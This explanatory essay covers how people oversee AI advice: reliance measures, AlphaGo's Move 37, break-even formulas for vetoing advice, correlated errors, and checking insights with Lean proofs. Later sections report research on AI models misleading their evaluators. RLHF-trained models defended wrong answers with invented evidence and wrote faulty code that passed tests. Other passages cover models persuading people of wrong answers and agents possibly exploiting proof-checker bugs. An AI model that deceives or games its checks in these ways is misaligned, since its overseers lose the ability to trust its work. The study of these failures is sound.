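# Scrutinising AI advice and accepting its novel insights

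## What an overseer of AI advice is asked to do

A decision-support system is software that recommends an answer to a person. Diagnostic programs suggest what may be wrong with a patient, scoring programs rate the risk of a loan, and coding assistants propose changes to software. The *overseer* is the person who decides whether to accept the recommendation and is responsible for the result. Researchers call this arrangement a judge-advisor system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, applies the term to AI, with the human as judge and the machine as advisor.

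Overseers of AI advice are asked to stop the system's errors and to use its judgement where it is better than their own. Lawmakers have mostly written rules for the first job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the European Union's AI Act as making human oversight a primary safeguard. Under the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias (the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong), interpret the outputs, and override or disregard them. These powers do little to help an overseer who is wrong when the system is right. The second job comes from whoever pays for the system, such as a hospital that buys diagnostic software hoping it will catch what the doctors miss.

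### The terms, with a doctor as the example

Suppose a patient has chest pain that gets worse when she twists. Her doctor thinks she has strained a muscle and plans to send her home. The diagnostic system reports a probable blood clot in the lung and recommends starting a blood thinner immediately, which would help against a clot but could cause dangerous bleeding.

The doctor can compare the recommendation with the symptoms, or order a scan first. This is *scrutiny*, which means using one's own knowledge or a test to judge a recommendation's content before acting on it. The doctor can instead start the drug because the system has been right about clots before. This is *deference*, which means accepting a recommendation because of who or what gave it, without judging its content.

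If the patient does have a clot, the system's recommendation is a *novel insight*, correct advice that the overseer would not have reached and that may look wrong to them. If the doctor sends her home anyway, that is *underreliance*, rejecting correct advice. If the patient has only strained a muscle and the doctor gives her the drug, that is *overreliance*, following incorrect advice.

Researchers use "overreliance" in slightly different senses. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that they typically count both accepting incorrect output and delegating decisions that people should not delegate as overreliance. The narrower sense, which covers only accepting incorrect output, is easier to measure and distinguishes overreliance from deference. In this sense, a doctor who defers to a correct diagnosis without checking it is not overrelying.

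Researchers use different standards to judge how people rely on AI advice. Raees and Papangelis favour defining appropriate reliance as the ability "to discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice and to act upon that discrimination". By this definition, a person who always obeys a highly accurate system gets good results but does not rely on it appropriately, because they are merely complying. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that some studies test only whether the person and system together decide better than the person alone. An overseer who accepts everything passes that test whenever the system is the better judge, though the overseer's purpose is then unclear.

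Accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice may not be equally harmful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), which concerns India's community health workers, argues that designers should guard against overreliance first. A worker who rejects a correct answer can still fall back on her training, supervisors and peers, so at worst the chatbot has added nothing, whereas a worker who acts on an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose. This argument is sensible as long as the fallback is decent. It weakens as the system becomes better than ordinary practice, because rejecting correct advice then leaves patients with care that fails some of them, such as the woman with the clot, for whom standard care meant being sent home.

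### Bainbridge's operator

The predicament is older than modern AI. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described it in process plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, gives the work to a machine, and then asks the same operator to monitor the machine.

Vigilance experiments found that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

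Even an attentive operator faces what Bainbridge calls "a more serious irony". The automatic system is there because it does the job better than the operator, who must now judge whether it is doing the job well. In complex processes, this requires knowing what correct behaviour looks like, which takes special training or special displays. Where engineers can specify the decisions fully, the computer makes them faster than a person can, takes more dimensions into account and applies more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge at some higher level whether the decisions are "acceptable". Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", because if the computer is used where human judgement is inadequate, it is unclear by what standard the operator should accept one decision and refuse another.

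Bainbridge's "impossible" is probably too strong as a general rule. She was writing about control in real time, and she ends by observing that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A person whose judgement is worse than the computer's on average may also still recognise a gross failure, such as a tank about to overflow. But oversight has become harder in one respect since 1983. Bainbridge's computer followed rules that engineers had specified, so somebody with enough time could compare its behaviour with the rules. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, so the overseer has no such rules to check and must rely mostly on judging whether the output is acceptable.

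Bainbridge also argued that for operators to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and criteria, and work at a rate, that they can follow, even where this is not the most efficient method technically. Otherwise, operators who disagree with the computer cannot trace back through its decisions to see how far they agree with it. Training methods that keep an AI system within what people understand face the same trade-off between efficiency and ease of monitoring. Bainbridge also cites a study in which operators performed worse with computer aid than without it, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

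Overseers may also lose skills over time. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Mitchell and colleagues raise the same concern about AI agents, systems that perform many steps on their own, and argue that prolonged use erodes the abilities needed for oversight. Their paper is a position paper, and they describe part of the evidence for lost skill as early. If they are right, the gap between system and overseer widens both because systems improve and because overseers become less skilled.

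### Move 37

The standard example of an insight that experts took for a mistake comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who held 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. It placed the stone on the fifth line, unusually far from the edge.

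Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank giving the English commentary, told the American Go E-Journal that the move "really took me by surprise". Kahn (2019) reports in *Learning to love the bot* that experts at first assumed the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. The computer scientist Ken Regan recalls in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* that he thought it was a beginner's move, because it let White firm up the whole right side, and territory near the edge is the most valuable on the board. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, says in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that the move went "against all conventional teaching". Lee spent more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes on a reply.

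By Google's account, AlphaGo put the chance that a human would play Move 37 at one in 10,000. That figure describes human habits, not the quality of the move. AlphaGo had first learned a model of plausible moves from the games of human experts and had then improved by playing against itself. Redmond heard from the programmers that the move was at the edge of what the program searched, and that it became the first choice after the program analysed the variations that followed. The program was therefore estimating both how likely a person was to play a move and how likely the move was to lead to a win, and Move 37 scored low on the first and high on the second. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said afterwards that AlphaGo had been confident of victory from the midway point, while the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead, as American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win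 to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reported.

Go has an exact score, so nobody had to take AlphaGo's confidence on trust. The match used Chinese rules and gave White 7.5 points for moving second, with the half point ruling out a tie (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*). *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (British Go Association, 2016) reports that Lee resigned the second game with AlphaGo a few points ahead. A spectator could know who had won without understanding Move 37. For the reverse case, in which a machine guards against human slips, Bainbridge had similarly preferred checks on the effects of actions, because these assume nothing about the strategy behind them.

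However, the score shows who won the game but is much weaker evidence about any single move. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls Move 37 decisive and says that the stone turned out to be in exactly the right position a hundred or so moves later. But *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* says that the move did not win the game and that expert commentary had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. Better evidence about the move came later, when AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) ran the game through KataGo, a newer Go program. KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. So Move 37 was a good move, though perhaps not the one that won the game, and part of the evidence for this comes from another AI program.

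Commentators wondered throughout the match whether AlphaGo's odd moves were mistakes, and usually they were not. In the fourth game, however, Lee played a brilliant move 78, which Google gave a one in 10,000 chance of being played, and AlphaGo replied with a blunder. Business Insider's *Humanity's best Go player finally beat Google's DeepMind computer* reported that Hassabis confirmed the mistake. AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning was still around 70% at move 79 and fell only at move 87, according to NPR's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016).

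The fifth game produced a less clear case. AlphaGo made an exchange that let a group of its own stones die, and Fan Hui wondered whether it was another critical blunder. He then studied the data and found that the estimated chance of winning had barely changed. In *Challenge Match*, Fan calls the choice foolish for anyone seeking the best move, but adds that AlphaGo was by no means behind, since the dead stones proved useful later. AlphaGo won the game.

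Suppose a strong professional could veto AlphaGo's moves. DeepMind's programmers could not have done this job, since they said they were not good enough players to test the program's weaknesses. A professional who vetoed whatever looked wrong might well have stopped the blunder in game four, but would also have stopped Move 37. One who trusted the program's estimate would have let both through. The next section makes this argument formally.

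### Advice without a final score

Kahn asked company directors how a board will tell Move 37 from "a 737 crash". He meant the two fatal accidents of the Boeing 737 Max 8, in which an automated system acted on faulty sensor data and the pilots had no easy way to find that out. Directors have no final score to judge a decision by. They make few very large decisions and seldom learn what the rejected option would have brought. The doctor is often in the same position. If she gives the blood thinner without a scan and the patient recovers, she may never know whether there was a clot.

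AI systems now offer surprising answers both in fields where answers can be checked quickly and in fields where checking takes years. In March 2026, Hassabis listed among AlphaGo's successors AlphaProof, which proves formal mathematical statements, and AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that found a new way to multiply matrices. A mathematician can test those results by checking the proof or carrying out the multiplication. Another system, an "AI co-scientist", independently arrived at a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing and validating by experiment. If the AI had suggested it first, the researchers would have had to decide whether an unproven idea deserved those years of work.

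Much AI advice now comes as finished work, whereas older systems gave a single prediction or risk score. Mitchell and colleagues (August 2026) describe agents that generate intermediate actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them, often for tasks with no single correct answer to check against. The person who asked for the work usually has to approve it too. *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026) points out that this person may keep prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to the details that need human judgement.

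## The dilemma as an argument and a calculation

A Go professional with a veto over AlphaGo would probably have stopped both its blunder and its best surprise. The general argument behind that example has four premises:

1. Advice changes a decision only where it differs from what the overseer would have done anyway.
2. A veto improves a decision only where the advice is wrong.
3. Wrong advice and novel insights both reach the overseer as the same thing, a disagreement.
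4. An overseer who is less able than the system cannot reliably tell them apart.

The premises of the dilemma are mostly true, but each needs a qualification. With those qualifications, they support a weaker conclusion than the claim that anyone who oversees a more able system must either lose its insights or let its errors through.

### Testing the premises

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. The definition reflects the claim that advice matters only when the person and the AI disagree. If the doctor and the diagnostic system both think the patient has strained a muscle, the patient goes home whether or not the doctor listens to the system.

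Agreement can still change how sure the doctor is. Suppose there are only two possible diagnoses, the doctor is right in 70% of cases, the system is right in 90%, and their errors are independent. They will agree in 66 cases out of 100 and be right in 63 of those, so a doctor who was 70% sure can be about 95% sure once the system agrees. She might then skip a scan she would otherwise have ordered. In the three cases where they agree on the wrong diagnosis, nothing prompts anybody to look again. So the premise holds for choosing between two answers but not for deciding how much more to check.

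Vetoing wrong advice helps only if the overseer's own answer is better. This is guaranteed when there are only two possible answers, but with three, a doctor who rejects "clot" in favour of "strain" is still wrong if the patient has pneumonia. Vetoing correct advice does less damage if it leads to a test. If the doctor refuses to start the blood thinner but orders a scan, the scan will probably show the clot, and treatment is delayed by an hour or two.

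The claim that errors and insights look the same is true if the person knows only that the AI disagrees with them. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) formally describes human oversight as a function that takes the case, the machine's prediction and the person's own expertise, and returns "accept" or "reject". None of these inputs labels the prediction as right or wrong. But disagreements also differ in the reasons the system gives, the kind of case, and how confident the system is, and these differences might help the person tell errors from insights.

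In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave questions on knowledge, long documents and deception to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to more than 420 people recruited online. The model's confidence was little help in telling its right answers from its wrong ones, because it was distributed similarly over both. On the deception questions, it separated them no better than chance.

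The premise about the less able overseer is the most open to dispute. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes much the same irony in AI-assisted medical diagnosis that Bainbridge described earlier. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that a superhuman system would choose actions for reasons that humans would not understand by default.

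However, a person who is less accurate than the system on average can still be a useful judge of its advice. The doctor may have information the system lacks, for example that the patient spent yesterday moving furniture. She may also be better at judging a diagnosis than at producing one. Which of them is more accurate can also depend on the kind of case. In one of the deception tests, Xu and colleagues found that people caught patterns of social manipulation while the model caught technical threats. A person's value as an overseer therefore depends on how well they can tell wrong advice from right advice.

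The *hit rate* (HR) is the share of correct contradicting advice that the overseer follows, and the *false alarm rate* (FAR) is the share of incorrect contradicting advice that she follows. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice, which shows up as a hit rate above the false alarm rate. If the rates are equal, her decisions are unrelated to whether the advice is correct. For example, a doctor with equal rates who rejects half of all contradicting advice stops half of the errors and loses half of the insights. If her hit rate is higher than her false alarm rate, she loses fewer insights for each error she stops. The premises therefore imply a trade-off between stopping errors and keeping insights, which improves with discrimination and disappears only when discrimination is perfect.

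### What is actually impossible

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves a related impossibility result. It considers a person and an algorithm that each give a probability for a yes-or-no question. Both are calibrated, meaning that when either gives a probability of 95%, it is right 95% of the time. A fixed rule then turns the two probabilities into one answer, for example by averaging them or following the more confident of the two.

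Peng and colleagues prove that any such rule will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless it essentially always follows the same one. This is because calibration describes each party's record over all cases, and that record may not hold in the cases where they disagree. Suppose the doctor is 95% sure in each of 100 cases and is wrong in five of them. If the system contradicts her in exactly those five and in one other, she is right in only one of the six disagreements. She is still perfectly calibrated, and she is as confident in those six cases as in the rest.

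The theorem rules out a guarantee, but success is still possible where something more is known. Peng and colleagues identify two things that would be enough: independent predictions, or data on how the two parties' answers and the truth vary together. As an exception to the theorem, it is always safe to let one party decide and have the other override only when completely certain, not just very confident. This fits the doctor who sees that the system has recommended a drug to which the patient has a known, life-threatening allergy.

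### How often an advised overseer is right

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for the accuracy of a person who decides with AI advice on a two-option task:

accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1−pAI)(1−FAR) + (1−pH)pAI·HR

Here pH is the probability that the person would be right alone, and pAI is the probability that the system is right. The first term covers cases where both are right. The second covers cases where the person is right, the system is wrong and the person rejects its advice. The third covers cases where the person is wrong, the system is right and the person follows it. Cases where both are wrong add nothing.

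The formula assumes that people do not change their minds when the system agrees with them. It can multiply the probabilities because it also assumes that the person's errors and the system's errors are independent, so that a case the system gets wrong is no harder than usual for the person.

Take a doctor with pH = 0.7 and a system with pAI = 0.9, and suppose that she follows 60% of correct contradicting advice and 40% of incorrect contradicting advice. In 1,000 cases this gives:

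| Before advice | Cases | Right decisions after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 630 | 630 |
| Doctor right, system wrong | 70 | 42 |
| Doctor wrong, system right | 270 | 162 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 834 |

Advice raises the doctor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.834, but she would have scored 0.90 by accepting every recommendation. She vetoed 42 wrong recommendations, but also 108 correct ones.

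Guo and colleagues separate two ways of losing accuracy here. One is following the AI too rarely or too often, and the other, which they call *discrimination loss*, is following it in the wrong cases. Suppose the case notes contain enough information to settle every disagreement, so that a perfect judge would be right 970 times. The doctor follows the system in 190 of the 340 disagreements. If she had instead followed it in 190 cases where it was right, she would have made 890 correct decisions. She therefore loses 80 correct decisions by following the system too rarely, and another 56 by following it in the wrong cases. Telling her to trust the system more would address the 80, but only better judgement or better information can recover the 56.

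### When a veto beats automatic acceptance

Compared with automatic acceptance, a veto gains the errors it stops and loses the insights it blocks. It therefore raises accuracy only if

pH(1−pAI)(1−FAR) > (1−pH)pAI(1−HR)

which rearranges to

(1−FAR)/(1−HR) > (1−pH)pAI / [pH(1−pAI)]

The left side is how many times more likely the overseer is to reject a wrong recommendation than a correct one. The right side is the odds that the system is right when the two disagree. In the example those odds are 270 to 70, or about 3.9, but the doctor's ratio is only 1.5, because she rejects 60% of wrong advice and 40% of correct advice. Equivalently, more than half of an overseer's vetoes have to be justified, and only 28% of the doctor's are.

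If the system improves to pAI = 0.99 while the doctor stays the same, the threshold rises to about 42. She now disagrees with the system in 304 cases out of 1,000, and the system is wrong in seven of them. An overseer equally good at spotting right and wrong advice would have to judge about 98% of the disagreements correctly to improve on the system alone, compared with 79% before. People fall short even with weaker systems. In ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, the threshold was about 1.6 and the overseers' ratio was about 1.2.

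It might seem that the doctor could do better simply by using her veto more sparingly. Berger and colleagues borrow a measure of discrimination from signal detection theory, d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR), where z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. A person who cannot discriminate at all scores 0, and the doctor scores about 0.5. Keeping d′ fixed and changing only her willingness to follow the system gives these results, with pAI back at 0.9:

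| Hit rate | False alarm rate | Ratio of rejection rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 0.770 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.834 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 2.2 | 0.888 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 3.4 | just under 0.900 |

The ratio improves as she saves her veto for the advice that looks worst to her, and on this model it eventually passes 3.9. But by then she hardly ever uses the veto, and the most she can gain over automatic acceptance is less than one correct decision in 10,000. So in principle an overseer who is even slightly able to tell good advice from bad can always add something, but the gain can be too small to justify her time.

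Her time may also become more expensive. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. When errors are rare, overseers mostly review correct output, so the pay needed to keep them vigilant rises sharply as the system becomes more reliable. An organisation may then rationally prefer a less reliable system, or give up on oversight and accept occasional failures. Under the break-even condition, the better system also requires a more discriminating overseer, which makes the problem worse.

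On this arithmetic, the most promising way out seems to be to treat different kinds of cases differently. Suppose the accuracies are reversed for one kind of patient, so that the doctor is right 90% of the time and the system 70%. The threshold for these patients is about 0.26, and the doctor should reject every recommendation that contradicts her. She only has to recognise the kind of patient, not judge each recommendation. Bastani and Cachon similarly favour systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others over systems that are uniformly reliable.

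### When an error costs more than a missed insight

So far every wrong decision has counted the same. Suppose instead that accepting an error costs k times as much as missing an insight. Each error stopped is then worth k insights, so the threshold is divided by k:

(1−FAR)/(1−HR) > (1−pH)pAI / [k·pH(1−pAI)]

With pAI = 0.99 and k = 50, the threshold falls from about 42 to about 0.85. An overseer who rejects all contradicting advice has a ratio of 1, which is above the threshold, so even she does better than automatic acceptance. In 1,000 cases, automatic acceptance lets through seven errors with a loss of 50 each, for a total of 350. Rejecting every disagreement misses 297 insights with a loss of 1 each, for a total of 297. Cases where both the AI and the overseer are wrong add the same loss under either policy and can be left out.

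The doctor who follows 60% of correct advice and 40% of incorrect advice has a cost of about 259, which is lower than if she always accepted the advice or ignored it whenever it contradicted her. So a mediocre overseer can be worth having when errors are serious, depending on the system's accuracy. If the system were right only 90% of the time, she would do better to ignore it whenever it contradicted her, because the harm from the errors she accepted would far outweigh the benefit of the insights she gained. If it were right 99.9% of the time, automatic acceptance would have the lowest cost. With these acceptance rates, her selective veto is the best of the three policies only when the system's accuracy is between about 98.7% and 99.4%. She could widen that range by adjusting how readily she uses the veto.

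A large k also needs a reason. It makes sense when the overseer's own plan is a decent fallback, as with India's community health workers. If the doctor wants to give the drug and the system recommends sending the patient home, following the system is the cautious choice, and wrongly rejecting its advice may do more harm than wrongly following it. An organisation that sets one k for all of a system's advice assumes that the overseer's own plan is always the safe one.

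### Errors that the overseer shares

Independence is a generous assumption, because hard cases tend to be hard for everybody. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of language models judging the same claims, but the identity they use holds for any two judges. If their error rates are e1 and e2, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

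probability that both are wrong = e1·e2 + ρ√[e1(1−e1)·e2(1−e2)]

For the doctor and the 90% system, the error rates are 0.3 and 0.1. With ρ = 0, they are both wrong in 30 cases out of 1,000. With ρ = 0.2, a fairly modest correlation, they are both wrong in about 57. The doctor's diagnosis then contradicts only about 43 of the system's 100 errors, down from 70, and the threshold rises from 3.9 to about 5.7. At the highest correlation these error rates allow, about 0.51, the doctor is wrong whenever the system is, so every disagreement is an insight and a veto can only do harm.

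The doctor's best case is that she and the system never make the same mistake. Even then, the threshold falls only to 3, because she still makes three times as many errors as the system. It helps if an overseer and the system make different mistakes, but this cannot make up for a large difference in accuracy unless she can also tell which of them is more likely to be wrong in a given case.

Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the model's errors overlapped a good deal with people's. The model answered 68.9% of questions correctly, and the people answered 49.9% correctly by majority vote. If their errors had been independent, the model would have been wrong and the people right on about 15.5% of questions. The actual figure was 8.9%, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.3. Part of this correlation comes from mixing easy and very hard tests, including one on which both scored below 20%.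 The participants were laypeople, and specialists' errors might have overlapped less with the model's. Always choosing the better of the two answers would have added 8.9 percentage points to the model's score. Xu and colleagues' best method chose between the answers according to confidence and added 0.4 points, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably.

People have one advantage as overseers of AI. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that human decisions correlate less with machines' decisions than with other humans'. But training may erode this advantage. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that an AI agent trained on systematically flawed human judgements will make errors that later human reviewers are unlikely to catch. This training would raise the correlation between the agent's decisions and its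 overseers', because the agent would learn their mistakes.

### Errors that persuade

The arguments a system gives can also affect the overseer's judgement, which changes the hit rate and the false alarm rate. The same paper also warns that training on human feedback optimises AI-generated research to appear correct to human judges.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found this effect in an experiment reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. People judged a small model's answers from before and after this training, with three minutes for each question about a long passage and ten minutes for each program. They approved of the trained model's answers more often, but those answers were hardly more likely to be correct. In one version of the question task, the share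 of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

The trained model learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. It also wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests and contained fewer of the common errors that people check for. The training had removed the errors that evaluators would notice and left others in place, though nobody had set out to make the model deceptive.

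These acceptance rates cover all wrong answers, including those the evaluators might have chosen themselves, so they are not exactly false alarm rates. But they show how much could change. If the doctor's false alarm rate rose from 0.40 to 0.65 and her hit rate stayed at 0.60, her accuracy would fall only from 0.834 to about 0.82, but her ratio would fall from 1.5 to below 0.9. She would be more likely to reject correct advice than wrong advice, and would do better to stop using her judgement on disagreements.

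Deliberate persuasion does not always go that far. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran a two-option quiz in which a persuader argued for the right answer on about half of the questions and the wrong answer on the rest. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, argued for the right answer, quiz takers chose it 88.6% of the time. When it argued for the wrong answer, they chose that answer 45.7% of the time. For human persuaders the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%.

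So the quiz takers could still tell right advice from wrong, although wrong arguments from the model left them less accurate than people who took the quiz alone. The model's advantage over human persuaders was about 10 percentage points when arguing for wrong answers. It was only 3.5 points for right answers, perhaps partly because people were already choosing most of those. The model's influence faded during the quiz as people learned it was unreliable. A system that is right 99% of the time would give its overseers far fewer chances to learn that it can be wrong.

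## Checking answers one could not have found

People often recognise a good answer they could not have produced. Few people could find the two prime numbers that multiply to 10,403, but anybody with a calculator can confirm that 101 and 103 do. The doctor in the previous section had no such check, because she judged the system's diagnosis with the same medical knowledge she used to reach her own. If checking an answer is usually much easier than finding it, an overseer less able than the AI can reject its errors and still accept its insights, which resolves most of the dilemma.

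### Yudkowsky, Christiano and Wentworth

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a numbered list of dangers from advanced AI in June 2022. In points 28 to 30, he argued against relying on humans to check an AI's outputs. A system smarter than its overseers considers options that they do not, so they cannot retrace its search. Its outputs take effect in a world that nobody fully understands, so people cannot tell by inspecting an output whether its consequences will be good. A plan that achieves something people cannot yet achieve must use facts they do not know, so they cannot predict from their own knowledge what it will do. Yudkowsky concluded that if people can fully understand the effects of an AI's plan in advance, the AI must be much weaker than humans in that field.

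In point 36, Yudkowsky compared this to showing an air conditioner to people of the thirteenth century. Even given a correct design, they could not work out why the air would come out cold, because the design depends on physical laws that nobody then knew. He was mainly thinking of human minds, which people also understand poorly. A capable AI might influence its overseers by a method that would make no sense to them even if they saw it in advance.

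Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He called Yudkowsky's claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Yudkowsky had in mind people checking a "pivotal act", a single plan that would have to work the first time and be powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. Christiano expected AI systems to train on smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combine those abilities in large collaborative projects, so people would have many smaller contributions to check.

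Christiano stated most of his disagreements without arguing for them. As an important exception, he granted that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Ordinary commercial failures may therefore not expose the problem in time, and people will have to answer some of the highest-level questions by careful reasoning instead of trial and error.

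Both arguments have gaps. Yudkowsky's conclusion treats finding a plan and understanding it as the same ability, but a student can follow a proof that she would never have found, and a good explanation can teach an overseer the facts that a plan depends on. Christiano's evidence comes from research in which colleagues mostly want their mistakes found, but training an AI system on human approval pushes it toward mistakes that reviewers miss, as happened in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

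John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, attacked the general principle later in 2022. The belief that checking an answer is easier than finding one comes partly from computer science. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists think that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. Wentworth objected that this makes checking easier only among problems selected for being easy to check. His counterexample was writing a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops running. Anybody can write a program that prints "hello" and stops, but no general method can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

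His counterexample also suggests a way around the difficulty. The checker can accept only programs that come with a proof that they halt. The author then does the hard work of finding the proof, and the checker only has to verify it. However, the checker will reject some programs that do halt, because their authors could not prove it.

### What an overseer can check

Some recommendations come with a mechanical certificate, extra information that lets a simple procedure confirm the answer, as a formal proof does for a theorem. An overseer who accepts advice that contradicts her only when it has a valid certificate has a false alarm rate close to zero, and her hit rate is the share of correct advice that comes with one.

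That rule can still be bad when certificates are scarce. With a doctor who is right 70% of the time and a system that is right 99% of the time, the threshold for beating automatic acceptance was about 42. To reach it, certificates would have to accompany about 98% of the correct contradicting advice. But if an error is 50 times as bad as a missed insight, the rule beats automatic acceptance even when certificates are rare. Mathematics is closer to this case, because people build on false theorems, while a true statement can wait for a proof.

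Other recommendations have no certificate, but the overseer can easily try them and undo them. If a coding assistant proposes rewriting a slow database query, the programmer can run both versions on a copy of the data, compare the results and times, and go back to the old version if something is wrong. She doesn't need to know why the new one is faster. Similarly, Yudkowsky's thirteenth-century observers could have switched on the air conditioner and felt the cold air. But in a trial, people notice only the effects they look for, under the conditions they try. The copy of the data, for example, may lack an unusual record on which the new query fails.

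People can judge the remaining recommendations only by their consequences, often when it is too late to undo them. Suppose an AI system advises a health service to start screening for a cancer ten years earlier in life. Officials can check the arithmetic and read the trials it cites, but they will not know for a decade or more whether the change saved lives, and they cannot undo the unnecessary operations it led to.

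A single invention can need more than one kind of check. Switching on an air conditioner shows that it cools the room, but manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants for decades before chemists realised in the 1970s that they could destroy the ozone layer. Christiano's reply fits the cooling, and Yudkowsky's argument the ozone damage. Starting small can sometimes turn an irreversible decision into a trial, but not when the harm takes decades to appear.

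### How a proof assistant works

Computer-checked proof is the clearest case in which people can scrutinise an insight they do not understand. A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical arguments written in a precise formal language. The most prominent in 2026 is Lean, and Mathlib is its main community library of definitions and proved theorems.

In Lean, a statement is a "type", roughly a description of a kind of object, and a proof is an object of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. When that function is applied to a proof of A, Lean accepts the result as a proof of B. If the function needs a proof of something slightly different from A, Lean rejects the step. A long proof consists of many such small steps, which all lead back to a few axioms.

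Lean makes these checks with a small program called the kernel. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing the argument sounds, whereas persuasive answers misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators. If the kernel applies the rules correctly, it rejects any proof that contains a bad step. A reader who knows that the kernel accepted every step therefore has good reason to believe the theorem without following the argument.

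This moves some of the trust from the proof's author to the software. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models became very good in 2026 at finding bugs in the Lean kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the requested proof. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen any agent try this unless told to.

A fault in Lean allowed one absurd proof to look valid. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company used Lean to request a one-byte piece of text from an extremely distant position. By Lean's logical definition the answer was an empty piece of text, but the compiled program returned the whole original. Together, the two answers "proved" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem,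 follows from a contradiction. The proof relied on an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler, so the kernel was not at fault. Anyone who had Lean list the proof's axioms would have seen the extra one. Lean's developers fixed the problem within five days.

To guard against bugs in the kernel, people usually export the proof and run it through several checkers written by different people, hoping that the checkers do not share a bug. Like seeking a second doctor's opinion, this relies on errors being independent. Breitner wanted something stronger and built con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. That guarantee assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, as most mathematicians do anyway.

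### Fermat, the finite simple groups and Riemann

Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into an intensive review, one reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles took about another year to repair it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that in August 2026 dozens of agents running its Claude model turned the repaired argument into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. According to the company's technical account, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, humans wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and occasional comments on priorities or encouragement. Before working on an intermediate statement, the agents usually had other agents check whether it was true, which caught several false statements early.

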